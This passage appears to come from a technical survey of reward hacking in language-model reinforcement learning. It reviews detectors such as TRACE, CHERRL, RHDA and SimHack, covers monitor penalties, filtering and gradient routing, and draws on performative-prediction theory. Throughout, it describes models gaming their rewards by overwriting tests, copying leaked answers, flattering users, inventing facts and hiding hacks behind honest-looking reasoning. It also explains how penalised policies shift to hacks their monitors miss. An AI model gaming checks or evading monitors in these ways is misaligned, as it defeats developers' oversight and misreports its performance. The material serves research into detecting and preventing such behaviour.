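They labeled the hacks using the same test with wrong hints as in the GRIFT experiments. For loopholes in the verifier, they instead rescored the responses with a repaired verifier.

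For comparison, other language models read the reasoning and looked for cheating. The paper reports that TRACE achieved gains of more than 65% over a monitor with 72 billion parameters in mathematics, and more than 30% over one with 32 billion in programming. Reading the text can fail because some policies exploited the loophole for negative answers by reasoning normally and adding a minus sign at the end, so their reasoning looked honest. When forced to answer early, these policies also gave negative numbers, which earned full reward wherever the reasoning was cut off.

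TRACE also worked when only some of the training data had a loophole. When about a quarter of the mathematics problems had leaked answers, its F1 score quickly rose above 0.8 once hacking appeared. In the mathematics runs, reasoning length and KL divergence changed in similar ways whether or not the model was hacking, but the TRACE score rose sharply only in the hacking model.

The claim that TRACE can discover unknown loopholes has weaker support. The researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it correctly identified the leaked problem numbers. Grouping by the text monitor's labels didn't reveal the loophole, so the TRACE scores did contain useful information. But the prompt had already told the model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, a clue that a developer facing a new loophole couldn't provide.

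TRACE also did less well in a later comparison by Wang, Pham and colleagues, a team that included TRACE's first author. In their GRIFT experiments, TRACE had F-1 scores of about 0.6 on programming and multiple-choice logic, and at most 0.53 in the early steps on mathematics. GRIFT did better on all three tasks, but unlike TRACE it needs someone to judge a few responses.

### When hacking doesn't take less reasoning

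TRACE becomes unreliable when a policy can solve a problem without its written reasoning. If it can answer at once but still writes two pages of checks, the area is large even though the answer is honest. Training can make this more common, either because the policy gets better at the task or because it learns to write unnecessary reasoning on easy problems. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring how much the scores rise on problems known to have no loopholes and adjusting the threshold accordingly. In one honest run the scores fell during training, so the threshold may need to be raised or lowered.

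Multiple-choice questions cause a related problem, because a policy can guess an answer before it starts reasoning. The guess may be a hack, but it looks the same on the curve as an immediate correct answer. If the policy already guesses or uses hints before reinforcement learning, that behaviour also raises the threshold and makes later hacks harder to catch.

Hacks that take more work should produce the opposite error, a small area for a dishonest response. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. Policies took longer to learn to exploit the harder hints, but they eventually earned nearly the same reward. A policy that has to work through such a hint can't give the answer at the first cut. But it has to write out the calculation, and the 72-billion-parameter text monitor caught these hacks more easily than direct copying.

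Results on the train puzzles also suggest that some hacks come late in the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini took shortcuts on 0 of 1,000 tasks at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on listing the trains when finding a rule becomes too difficult. If a model tries several rules before giving up, an early forced answer may contain a failed rule instead of the list, and the area TRACE measures would be small. This is an untested prediction, because they didn't run TRACE on these puzzles.

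A test that cuts reasoning short can't be used on a model that writes none. One small model trained on the "else" loophole stopped writing any reasoning, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison. A more capable model that solves hard problems without visible reasoning would be equally difficult to assess, because its honest answers and its hacks would both earn full reward at the first cut.

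## What happens when the policy itself shifts the data?

Training moves a policy towards whatever scores well, so it makes the responses that the evaluator overrates more common. Data shifts that the policy doesn't cause have no tendency to favor those responses.

Suppose all of a reference policy's responses are equally good. A reward model scores 98% of them correctly, overrates 1% by two points and underrates 1% by two points, so its errors average zero. A shift unrelated to the scores would, on average, leave the two kinds of error equally common. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1 instead moves towards a policy that reweights each response by exp(score). Under that policy, 7% of responses are overrated and 0.13% are underrated, a ratio of about 55 to 1. The reward model hasn't changed, but it now overrates the policy's responses on average.

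### Theories of data that respond to a model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of models that change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, the model's performative risk is

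PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because a change in the model alters both its predictions and the data.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

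- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount γ everywhere and so has one minimum.
- The gradient of the loss changes smoothly, at a rate of at most L, as the parameters or the data change.
- The data respond weakly to the model. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, and ε is less than γ/L.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In the simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

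The theory covers strategic classification, which closely resembles reward hacking. For example, loan applicants learn which features a bank's classifier rewards, such as the number of credit lines, and change them without becoming more likely to repay. In reinforcement learning, the policy takes the place of the applicants.

Reinforcement learning breaks several of the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, but a policy's responses to a frozen reward model differ greatly between step 100 and step 2,000. A small change in the reward can also shift the data a lot, because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data don't change continuously with the model. The theory also assumes a strongly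 convex loss, but adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so it has no unique minimizer.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits a policy that receives only scores. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) allows a model to reweight its inputs arbitrarily, as long as the same inputs remain possible. A language model meets this condition if it samples from all its tokens, but many developers exclude the least likely ones, which makes some responses impossible.

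Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied a case closer to policy training. A protein engineer measures a property of some proteins, such as brightness, trains a model to predict it and uses the model to design new proteins. The model affects which proteins are chosen but not how bright any given protein is. They call this feedback covariate shift. In their experiments, the probability of choosing a protein was proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of 1/β.

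The method gives each new protein a range of plausible values that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It compares the new protein with the labelled ones, weighting every protein, including the new one, by how much more likely the design procedure is to produce it than the original sampling was. The guarantee holds for any prediction model, but the range can become too wide to be useful. Suppose a developer has quality labels for 1,000 of the reference policy's responses, with weights that average 1. If a new response is more than about 111 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy, it carries over a tenth of the total weight. The labelled responses then have too little weight to exclude any value, so a 90% range has to include every possible quality. A typical response reaches that ratio when the current policy's KL divergence from the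 reference policy is about 4.7 nats.

Reinforcement learning satisfies one of this theory's assumptions, because the quality of a given response to a given prompt doesn't change during training. But the theory covers one round of design, while a policy goes through thousands of updates. A developer can partly get around this by setting aside some labels that influence neither the reward model nor the policy. As Fannjiang and colleagues explain, splitting the data this way turns the problem back into ordinary covariate shift. That stops being true once the developer uses the labels to choose a checkpoint or adjust the reward.

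### Why high scores contain large errors

A judge whose errors average zero will still tend to overrate its favourite response. If K responses are equally good, the one with the highest score is simply the one with the largest error. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound for this effect. When an ensemble chooses the best of K responses, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality is at most

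√(2v · log K)

plus the ensemble's average leniency on that prompt. Here v limits the spread of the errors in the ensemble's average score. If the errors follow a bell curve, v is their variance.

The proof is short. For errors z₁ to z_K and any positive number λ,

E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) · log(Σ E[exp(λz)]) ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all the errors. The second step assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Setting λ to √(2·log K / v) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound.

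For four judges whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, v is 0.625. The bound is then 1.86 points for the best of 16 responses and 2.63 points for the best of 256. If the judges' errors were independent, v would be 0.25, and the bounds would be 1.18 and 1.67. The bound grows slowly as the number of responses, K, increases, but it grows without limit. In simulations with 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

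The share of a high score that is due to error also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. The table shows the result of choosing the best of 16 responses when quality and error both follow bell curves and v = 0.625.

| Variance of true quality | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Most of the gain from selection is real when the responses vary widely in quality, but most of it is error when they are nearly equal. Successful training can therefore make later selection less reliable, because a policy that has learned a task well tends to give responses of similar quality.

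Each reinforcement-learning step applies a mild form of this selection, and training repeats it hundreds or thousands of times. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that use earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the errors still average zero and v still limits their spread, whatever the search has already found. They warn that this condition can fail when the policy and the judges adapt to each other. It can also fail with fixed judges. Once a policy has learned a style that the judges overrate by three points, the errors in its next batch will average about three points instead of zero.

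### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues corrected old preference labels for the policy's movement by weighting them, a method called importance weighting. For labels on single responses, the weight is

w = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Unlike a developer, a bank can't calculate such weights exactly, because it doesn't know the probability of receiving a particular application.

Knowing the weights doesn't prevent a few responses from dominating the average. The effective sample fraction measures how much information is left. It is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. Suppose the logarithm of w follows a bell curve with variance s² among the reference policy's responses. The weights must average 1, which means that log w averages −s²/2. The average squared weight is then exp(s²), and the KL divergence is s²/2, so

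effective fraction = exp(−s²) = exp(−2 · KL)

| KL divergence | Effective fraction | What 10,000 old labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 37% | 3,679 labels |
| 1 nat | 14% | 1,353 labels |
| 2 nats | 1.8% | 183 labels |
| 5 nats | 0.005% | less than one label |

Preference labels lose value faster because each one compares two responses. If the policy produces both responses independently, the exponent doubles, and at 2 nats 10,000 old comparisons are worth about three new ones.

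The formula assumes a bell curve, but it can be roughly right without one. For the policy that raises its rate of flattery from 5% to 60%, the KL divergence is 1.14 nats. The formula gives an effective fraction of 10%, and the exact answer is 14%. Importance weighting may therefore be useful early in training or when a strong penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. It is useless for a policy that has moved 40 nats by learning to reason at length.

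A developer could reduce the loss by weighting a summary of each response, such as its length. They could estimate the reward model's accuracy separately on short and long answers, then average the two figures according to how often the current policy produces each kind. Grouping responses can't increase the KL divergence and usually reduces it. But this method assumes that the reward model is as accurate on the new long answers as it was on the old ones, which may be false if the policy has learned to pad its guesses.

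### Refreshing the baseline and retraining the reward model

Another option is to replace the reference data with responses from a recent checkpoint. The current policy is then always close to its baseline, so importance weights stay manageable and a long period of legitimate learning doesn't trigger a distance alarm. But the new baseline can include hacked responses, which makes the hack look normal.

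Suppose a policy's hacking rate rises by one percentage point every 100 steps, and an alarm sounds if the estimated rate is three points above the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the alarm sounds at step 300. If the developer refreshes the baseline every 100 steps, the alarm never sounds, and by step 2,000 one response in five is a hack.

The KL divergence across many checkpoints can also be much larger than the sum of the divergences between them. If a normal distribution keeps its width and moves steadily in one direction, its KL divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the distance moved. Twenty equal moves of 0.1 nats each therefore produce a divergence of 40 nats, rather than 2. A monitor that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one would record 0.1 nats every time. Keeping the original reference data alongside the newer data makes it possible to measure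 the total shift.

Unlike refreshing the baseline, retraining the reward model on the policy's current responses can correct errors that people notice. If annotators mark down the long lists of warnings that a policy has learned to write, the new reward model will score them lower. But once the policy stops writing these lists, the next batch of labeled responses contains none, and a reward model trained only on that batch may overrate them again. This cycle would resemble the endless 1, 0, 1, 0 in the example from Perdomo and colleagues. Keeping the old comparisons in the training set should make it less likely.

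Retraining can also converge to a bad solution. A stable model generally doesn't have the lowest performative risk, although Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close if the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data are too sensitive. Even the lowest risk is only measured against the labels. If annotators never check citations, the reward model may match their preferences perfectly on answers full of invented medical trials, and more rounds of labelling or training would not change that. Wang and colleagues' survey calls this co-adaptation, in which the policy and the evaluator often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them.

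Scores from before and after each retraining of the reward model can't be compared directly, because reward models have no common zero point. If the reward model is retrained at step 1,000, a jump in the average score there may come from the new reward model rather than the policy. To compare the two periods, a developer has to score a fixed set of responses with both reward models.

### From watching to penalising

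A signal that influences training helps select the policy, so it also favors policies that benefit from the signal's errors. The strength of this selection depends on how the developer uses the signal. The table shows the decisions a signal would determine in a run of 400 steps with 256 responses per step.

| Use of the signal | What the signal decides |
|---|---|
| Watching | nothing |
| Stopping | when the run ends |
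| Choosing a checkpoint | which of, say, 20 saved policies to keep |
| Filtering | which of 102,400 responses can update the policy |
| Penalising | how much reward each of 102,400 responses gets |

Monitoring puts no pressure on the policy as long as nobody acts on the results. Stopping a run adds very little pressure, but a developer who restarts with new settings after every alarm and keeps the first run without one is selecting for runs that don't trigger the detector. Some of those runs may raise no alarm because the detector missed the hacking.

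Choosing the checkpoint with the best reading is a best-of-K selection. With 20 checkpoints, if the signal's errors follow a bell curve, the chosen one could look better than it is by an average of up to √(2 · log 20), or about 2.4, standard deviations. This is usually tolerable because the optimiser never receives the signal, so it can't push the policy further in the same direction.

Filtering and penalising act on individual responses at every training step. Many optimisers compare each response's reward with the average for its prompt, so removing or penalising one response also changes the updates for the others. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a programming problem. One is an honest but wrong attempt with a reward of 0.5, and the other three are hacks with a reward of 3.5 each. A monitor flags two of the hacks and misses the third. The table shows each response's reward relative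 to the average, where a positive number makes the response more likely.

| Response | No monitor | Filtering | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | −2.25 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Each flagged hack | +0.75 | no update | −0.75 |
| Missed hack | +0.75 | +1.5 | +2.25 |

Both interventions stop the flagged hacks from becoming more likely, but they also make the missed hack more likely, with the penalty having the larger effect. If the monitor had caught all three hacks, neither intervention would have made any hack more likely.

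### Real monitors and monitors with random errors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested these uses on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They built three environments in which the model learns to hack without any prompting or fine-tuning to encourage it:

| Environment | Hack |
|---|---|
| Programming problems | overwrite the tests |
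| Medical questions | agree with the patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Short biographies | invent facts to seem detailed |

Every experiment used ten random seeds. The policy wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the monitors could use only its answers and its hidden representations. One monitor was a judge with 235 billion parameters, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads those representations. In the main programming experiments, a flagged response lost 3 points, as many as a correct solution earned.

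Most runs still ended in hacking with either monitor. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and improving performance on the real task.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare monitors, because it combines missed hacks with false alarms. The researchers calculated the average rewards for hacking and for honest attempts under the 90% monitor. The table extends their calculation to the other monitors, using the accuracies measured before training. It assumes that hacks always pass the tests and that honest attempts succeed 35% of the time.

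| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Honest responses flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Only the 90% monitor gives honesty a clearly higher average reward than hacking. The judge barely changes the ranking even if its accuracy never falls, because it misses a third of the hacks. But these averages can't explain why the 70% monitor succeeded, since hacking still gets more than twice the reward of honesty under it. The kind of error matters too. If errors are random, no style of hack is safer than another, so the optimiser has no pattern to exploit.

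Results before training were also a poor guide to which judge would work best. Four judges had similar accuracy on a fixed test, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. The policy trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with the 235-billion-parameter judge.

Keeping a second judge out of the reward doesn't guarantee an independent check. In three runs that penalised responses flagged by the 235-billion-parameter judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

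To compare filtering with penalties, the researchers measured the strength of the monitor's signal as the size of its penalties relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Stronger signals suppressed hacking more, but they also raised the risk that a penalised policy would learn to evade the monitor. Weak or infrequent penalties did not suppress hacking at all. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and varied with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

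Filtering was the gentlest of these interventions, but the policy still learned to hack in four of ten runs, even when the researchers used the correct labels to filter out every hack. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem therefore stayed in the training data and received full reward. Failed attempts to overwrite the tests stayed in as well. The policy learned to overwrite tests from these examples, which the filter had correctly kept under the labels' definition. A filter for any attempt to overwrite the tests, successful or not, would have removed them.

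Filtering did help in the GRIFT experiments by Wang, Pham and colleagues, which applied the filter only once, after reinforcement learning had stopped. The policy therefore could not change in response to the filter and then encounter it again. This may partly explain the difference.

Wong and colleagues got better results by lowering the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, adding easier problems, using a stronger judge, and filtering instead of penalising when the monitor was a probe. In the medical environment, these changes reduced hacking to the rate of a policy trained without the loophole. With biographies, the improved judge suppressed hacking fully, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. Easier problems also helped without a monitor. In the programming environment, 60% of these runs hacked on the easiest problems, compared with all of them on the hardest.

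The researchers chose some of these thresholds using labelled examples from the same environments. A developer facing an unknown hack would have no such examples, so the results may be better than a label-free monitor would achieve.

### Using flags without a penalty

A flag can also decide which part of the network learns from a response. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, do this with a method called GRAFT:

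1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of trainable weights, the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Generate responses with both adapters switched on, and reward them as usual.
3. If the monitor flags a response, update only the forget adapter. Otherwise, update both.
4. After training, delete the forget adapter.

During training, the researchers also run the model without the forget adapter on separate tasks, preferably ones that can't be hacked, so that it learns to work in its final form.

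Unlike a penalty, the method lets a flagged hack keep its full reward, so a policy that has already learned a detectable hack gains nothing by switching to one that the monitor misses. The monitor's readings may therefore remain informative for longer. In experiments with a model of 135 million parameters and six simple tasks, the policy did not learn to favour undetectable hacks over detectable ones.

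The main experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters and an arithmetic game with three known hacks, only one of which the monitor detected. With a penalty, the policy stopped using that hack but used another in about 26% of its responses, so the monitor's record would have shown no hacking. With GRAFT, the policy used the detectable hack in up to 38% of responses during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, hacking of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the policy solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model in a version of the game without loopholes. Deleting an adapter wasn't enough by itself, since a policy trained with both adapters but without the flags still hacked in about 22% of responses.

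GRAFT often improves the real task less than a penalty does. If the policy starts hacking in every response, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is deleted, especially if the monitor wrongly flags honest responses. Deleting the adapter also may not remove the hacks that the monitor misses if they have little in common with those it catches.

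The evidence for GRAFT comes from conditions that favour it. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, and their monitors followed simple rules with known blind spots. They haven't tested GRAFT in reinforcement learning with a language-model judge or with tasks that take many steps.

GRAFT still needs a monitor that can flag individual hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tries to do without labelled examples by initialising one adapter with a direction in the network associated with hacking, so that the adapter absorbs hacking-related updates automatically. This suppressed about 63% of hacking, while versions with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

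## How early and how reliably do detectors find the onset of hacking?

A monitor that accurately classifies a fixed set of labelled responses may still flag hacking hundreds of training steps too late. To measure the delay, researchers need training runs where they know when hacking began, but in an ordinary run nobody can observe the true reward.

Experimenters get around this by planting a flaw, as Efroni did in 89 realistic terminal tasks and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) did earlier in text games. They record which responses exploit the flaw and use that record as an oracle, hidden from the detector. But both studies, like the Polynomaly benchmark, tested finished models, so there was no onset to find.

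Researchers also define onset differently. Wong and colleagues count a policy as hacking once responses that use the loophole outnumber correct ones. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, wait until half of all responses are hacks. A policy with 10% hacks and 8% correct answers has passed the first threshold but is far from the second, so detection delays from different studies aren't directly comparable.

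### A judge with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to test onset detection. It splits the proxy reward into two parts:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

A judge following a rubric gives the clean score, between 0 and 1. A second judge gives a bonus of 1 if it finds a specific planted feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers train the policy on the sum and record both parts.

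The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The team used two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench), and planted four biases in each, which favoured particular words or phrases, a rigid layout, a friendly closing, or praise for the answer itself. Six of the eight runs led to hacking.

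The definition of onset combines two measurements:

- The reward gap is the average proxy reward minus the average clean score. Because the bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earn it.
- Shortcut prevalence is the share of top-scoring responses that match a text pattern for the planted feature.

The researchers smooth the gap and the prevalence over five steps and find the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the prevalence. The reference onset is the step they find most often, and the earliest and latest steps they find give a range.

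Errors in the clean score cancel in the subtraction, so they can't distort the reward gap, but they could still hide a fall in true quality. Two of the researchers checked responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The definition marks the point at which the policy is exploiting the bonus on a noticeable scale, even if the clean score is still rising.

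### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478:

| Task | Planted bias | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | rigid layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
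| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful responses in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means no association, and 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones.

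Biases with higher ratios had earlier onsets on both tasks. A likely reason is that training reinforces whole responses. If good answers often end with a friendly phrase, training makes the phrase more common even if it adds nothing, and each use also earns the bonus. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, whose low clean scores offset part of the bonus.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. With three runs per task, chance alone would put the onsets in the predicted order on both tasks one time in 36. The researchers also repeated two of the runs, the HealthBench phrase and the VerInstruct layout, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. They report that the pattern held, but at each bonus size the layout run had the higher odds ratio and the later onset. The two runs used different tasks, which may explain the reversal.

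The size of the bonus had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset for the HealthBench phrase from step 133 to step 70.

Hacks also spread at different speeds after onset. Most grew rapidly within 100 steps, but the rigid layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, regardless of the bonus. When asked for this layout, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A hack that spreads this slowly has no clear starting step, so nobody can judge a detector's timing to within a few steps.

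### Eight detectors on six runs

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language-model agent that reads the training log, including the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy rewards, but not the clean scores or bonuses. It can sample responses from any step, calculate statistics and write its own analysis programs. In successful cases, it compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, and searched for the step where the shortcut began to spread.

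The team compared two versions of RHDA with four versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which read the same logs. They also tested two fixed monitors that read the policy's reasoning and answers, one with access to the proxy reward. The table gives the distance in steps between the reported and reference onsets, summed over the runs in which each detector found hacking. The third column counts only the distance outside the reference range.

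| Detector | Total error | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with proxy reward | 300 | 255 | 3 |

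The best version of RHDA had a total error of 120 steps, while giving the same onset for every run would produce a total error of at least 964, so RHDA's answers were informative. The gradual layout hack accounted for 82 of the 120 steps, and RHDA's answer for that hack was within the range.

RHDA's advantage over a general agent is less certain. When both used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, Claude Code's total error across six runs was 78 steps higher than RHDA's. But its error was 88 steps higher on a single run, the one with particular words planted in VerInstruct. On the other five runs combined, Claude Code's error was 94 steps and RHDA's was 104.

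These results also don't measure how soon a live monitor would detect a hack. The agents searched complete logs after training had ended, so they could see a fully developed hack at step 600 and trace it back to step 90. A live monitor at step 90 would have only the first few examples of the hack. In one exploratory trace, an agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and reported an onset at step 631 for a hack that began at step 116.

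The comparison gives no false-alarm rate either. It leaves out the two runs in which the policy never learned to hack, so a detector that always reported an onset would not be penalized for it. It also scores only the timing, not whether the detector identified the right hack. In the HealthBench self-praise run, Claude Code with Haiku reported growing response length at step 158, about 300 steps before the planted hack began. That may have been a false alarm, or it may have reflected a real bias in the clean judge, which CHERRL would not record.

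### Hacks that look ordinary in a single response

The fixed monitors checked three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, judging each step in isolation, and missed all three HealthBench hacks. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way and almost none did before.

Access to the proxy reward did not help. But the monitors read much less than the agents, about 0.1 million tokens per run compared with RHDA's 1.7 million, and they couldn't choose which steps to examine. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from judging each step separately.

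Detectors that examine one response at a time can still work when the hack leaves evidence in the response. TRACE checks whether answers earn their reward too early in the reasoning, and stress tests check whether scores depend on form. Both can miss a standard closing phrase that raises the score. The phrase may not shorten the reasoning, so TRACE may not detect it, and a stress test would show no drop in score unless the developer thought to remove the phrase. Tracking how often such phrases appear would reveal the change, but someone would still have to decide whether it made the answers better.

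CHERRL's comparison did not include KL divergence, Mahalanobis outliers, confidence scores, disagreement between reward models, energy loss, or the gradient fingerprints of Wang, Pham and colleagues. Most of these produce a number at every checkpoint, so researchers could compare all of them on the same six runs, preferably with the two non-hacking runs as controls.

### Predicting onset before training begins

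*SimHack* tries to forecast when a known exploit will become dominant. Deng and her colleagues' simulator tracks three probabilities for each training prompt, for a correct response, a hack and anything else. Training changes these probabilities by an amount Δ on the log-odds scale, which starts at zero. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

new Δ = Δ + η · (A · Δ + b)

Here η is the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the responses sampled at that step, including responses to other prompts, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. The simulator samples imaginary responses, applies the update and repeats. Running the whole simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onsets.

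In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin under eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order and the number of responses per prompt. The policy could cheat by writing its own test function to replace the hidden one.

The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much onset varies by chance under a single recipe. The simulator had less of an advantage for cautious planning, because both methods were about equally good at predicting the time by which a fifth of runs had started hacking (with losses of 0.079 and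 0.083).

Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Excluding that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset, and some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach the threshold. More responses per prompt led to earlier hacking, perhaps because they make a rare exploit easier to find. An exploit with a 1% chance of appearing in each response is about three times as likely to appear at least once in 64 responses as in 16. The order of problems also affected the onset. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings, and in real training the average onset with these was 97% later than with four simpler orderings.

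*SimHack* needs hidden tests as an oracle to label every response in its reference runs as correct, a hack or neither. It also needs labelled responses from the new policy before training. It can therefore help a developer choose a safer recipe when the exploit is known and detectable, but it can't warn of unknown exploits.

### Measuring exploits while they are rare

A developer could also try to measure the probability of an exploit before the policy uses it often enough to notice. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. Its method, called reasoning interpolation, has four steps:

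1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of exploits that contain no reasoning.
2. Let this copy, the donor, solve problems with reasoning, and keep the first few words of its reasoning when it uses an exploit.
3. Make the original model continue from those words.
4. Weight each resulting exploit by how likely the original model was to write those words, divided by how likely the donor was.

If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the donor to write a certain opening, and half of its continuations from that opening are exploits, the estimated exploit rate is 0.5/1,000, or 0.05%.

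The experiments used programming problems with two verifiers, one secure and one with a planted flaw. The team trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, and compared the estimates with the actual exploit rates:

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
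| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were between 60 and about 100,000 times too low. The estimate also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15, while the actual rate rose. At checkpoint 76, the estimate exceeded 100%, which is possible because the weights have no upper limit.

Most early exploits contained no reasoning about cheating. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no words such as "bypass" or "cheat" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. The policy seemed to find exploits by accident before it learned to use them deliberately. Openings that state a plan to cheat therefore miss most early hacks, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably miss them too.

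The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. With the later of two cut-offs, the trend ranked all six types that did so above all ten cases that didn't. When the openings came from a donor in a different model family, Qwen, the trend correctly ordered 82% of pairs made up of one case that exceeded 10% and one that didn't. Trends based on openings that Claude Sonnet wrote on request, or on the probability of example exploits, did no better than guessing.

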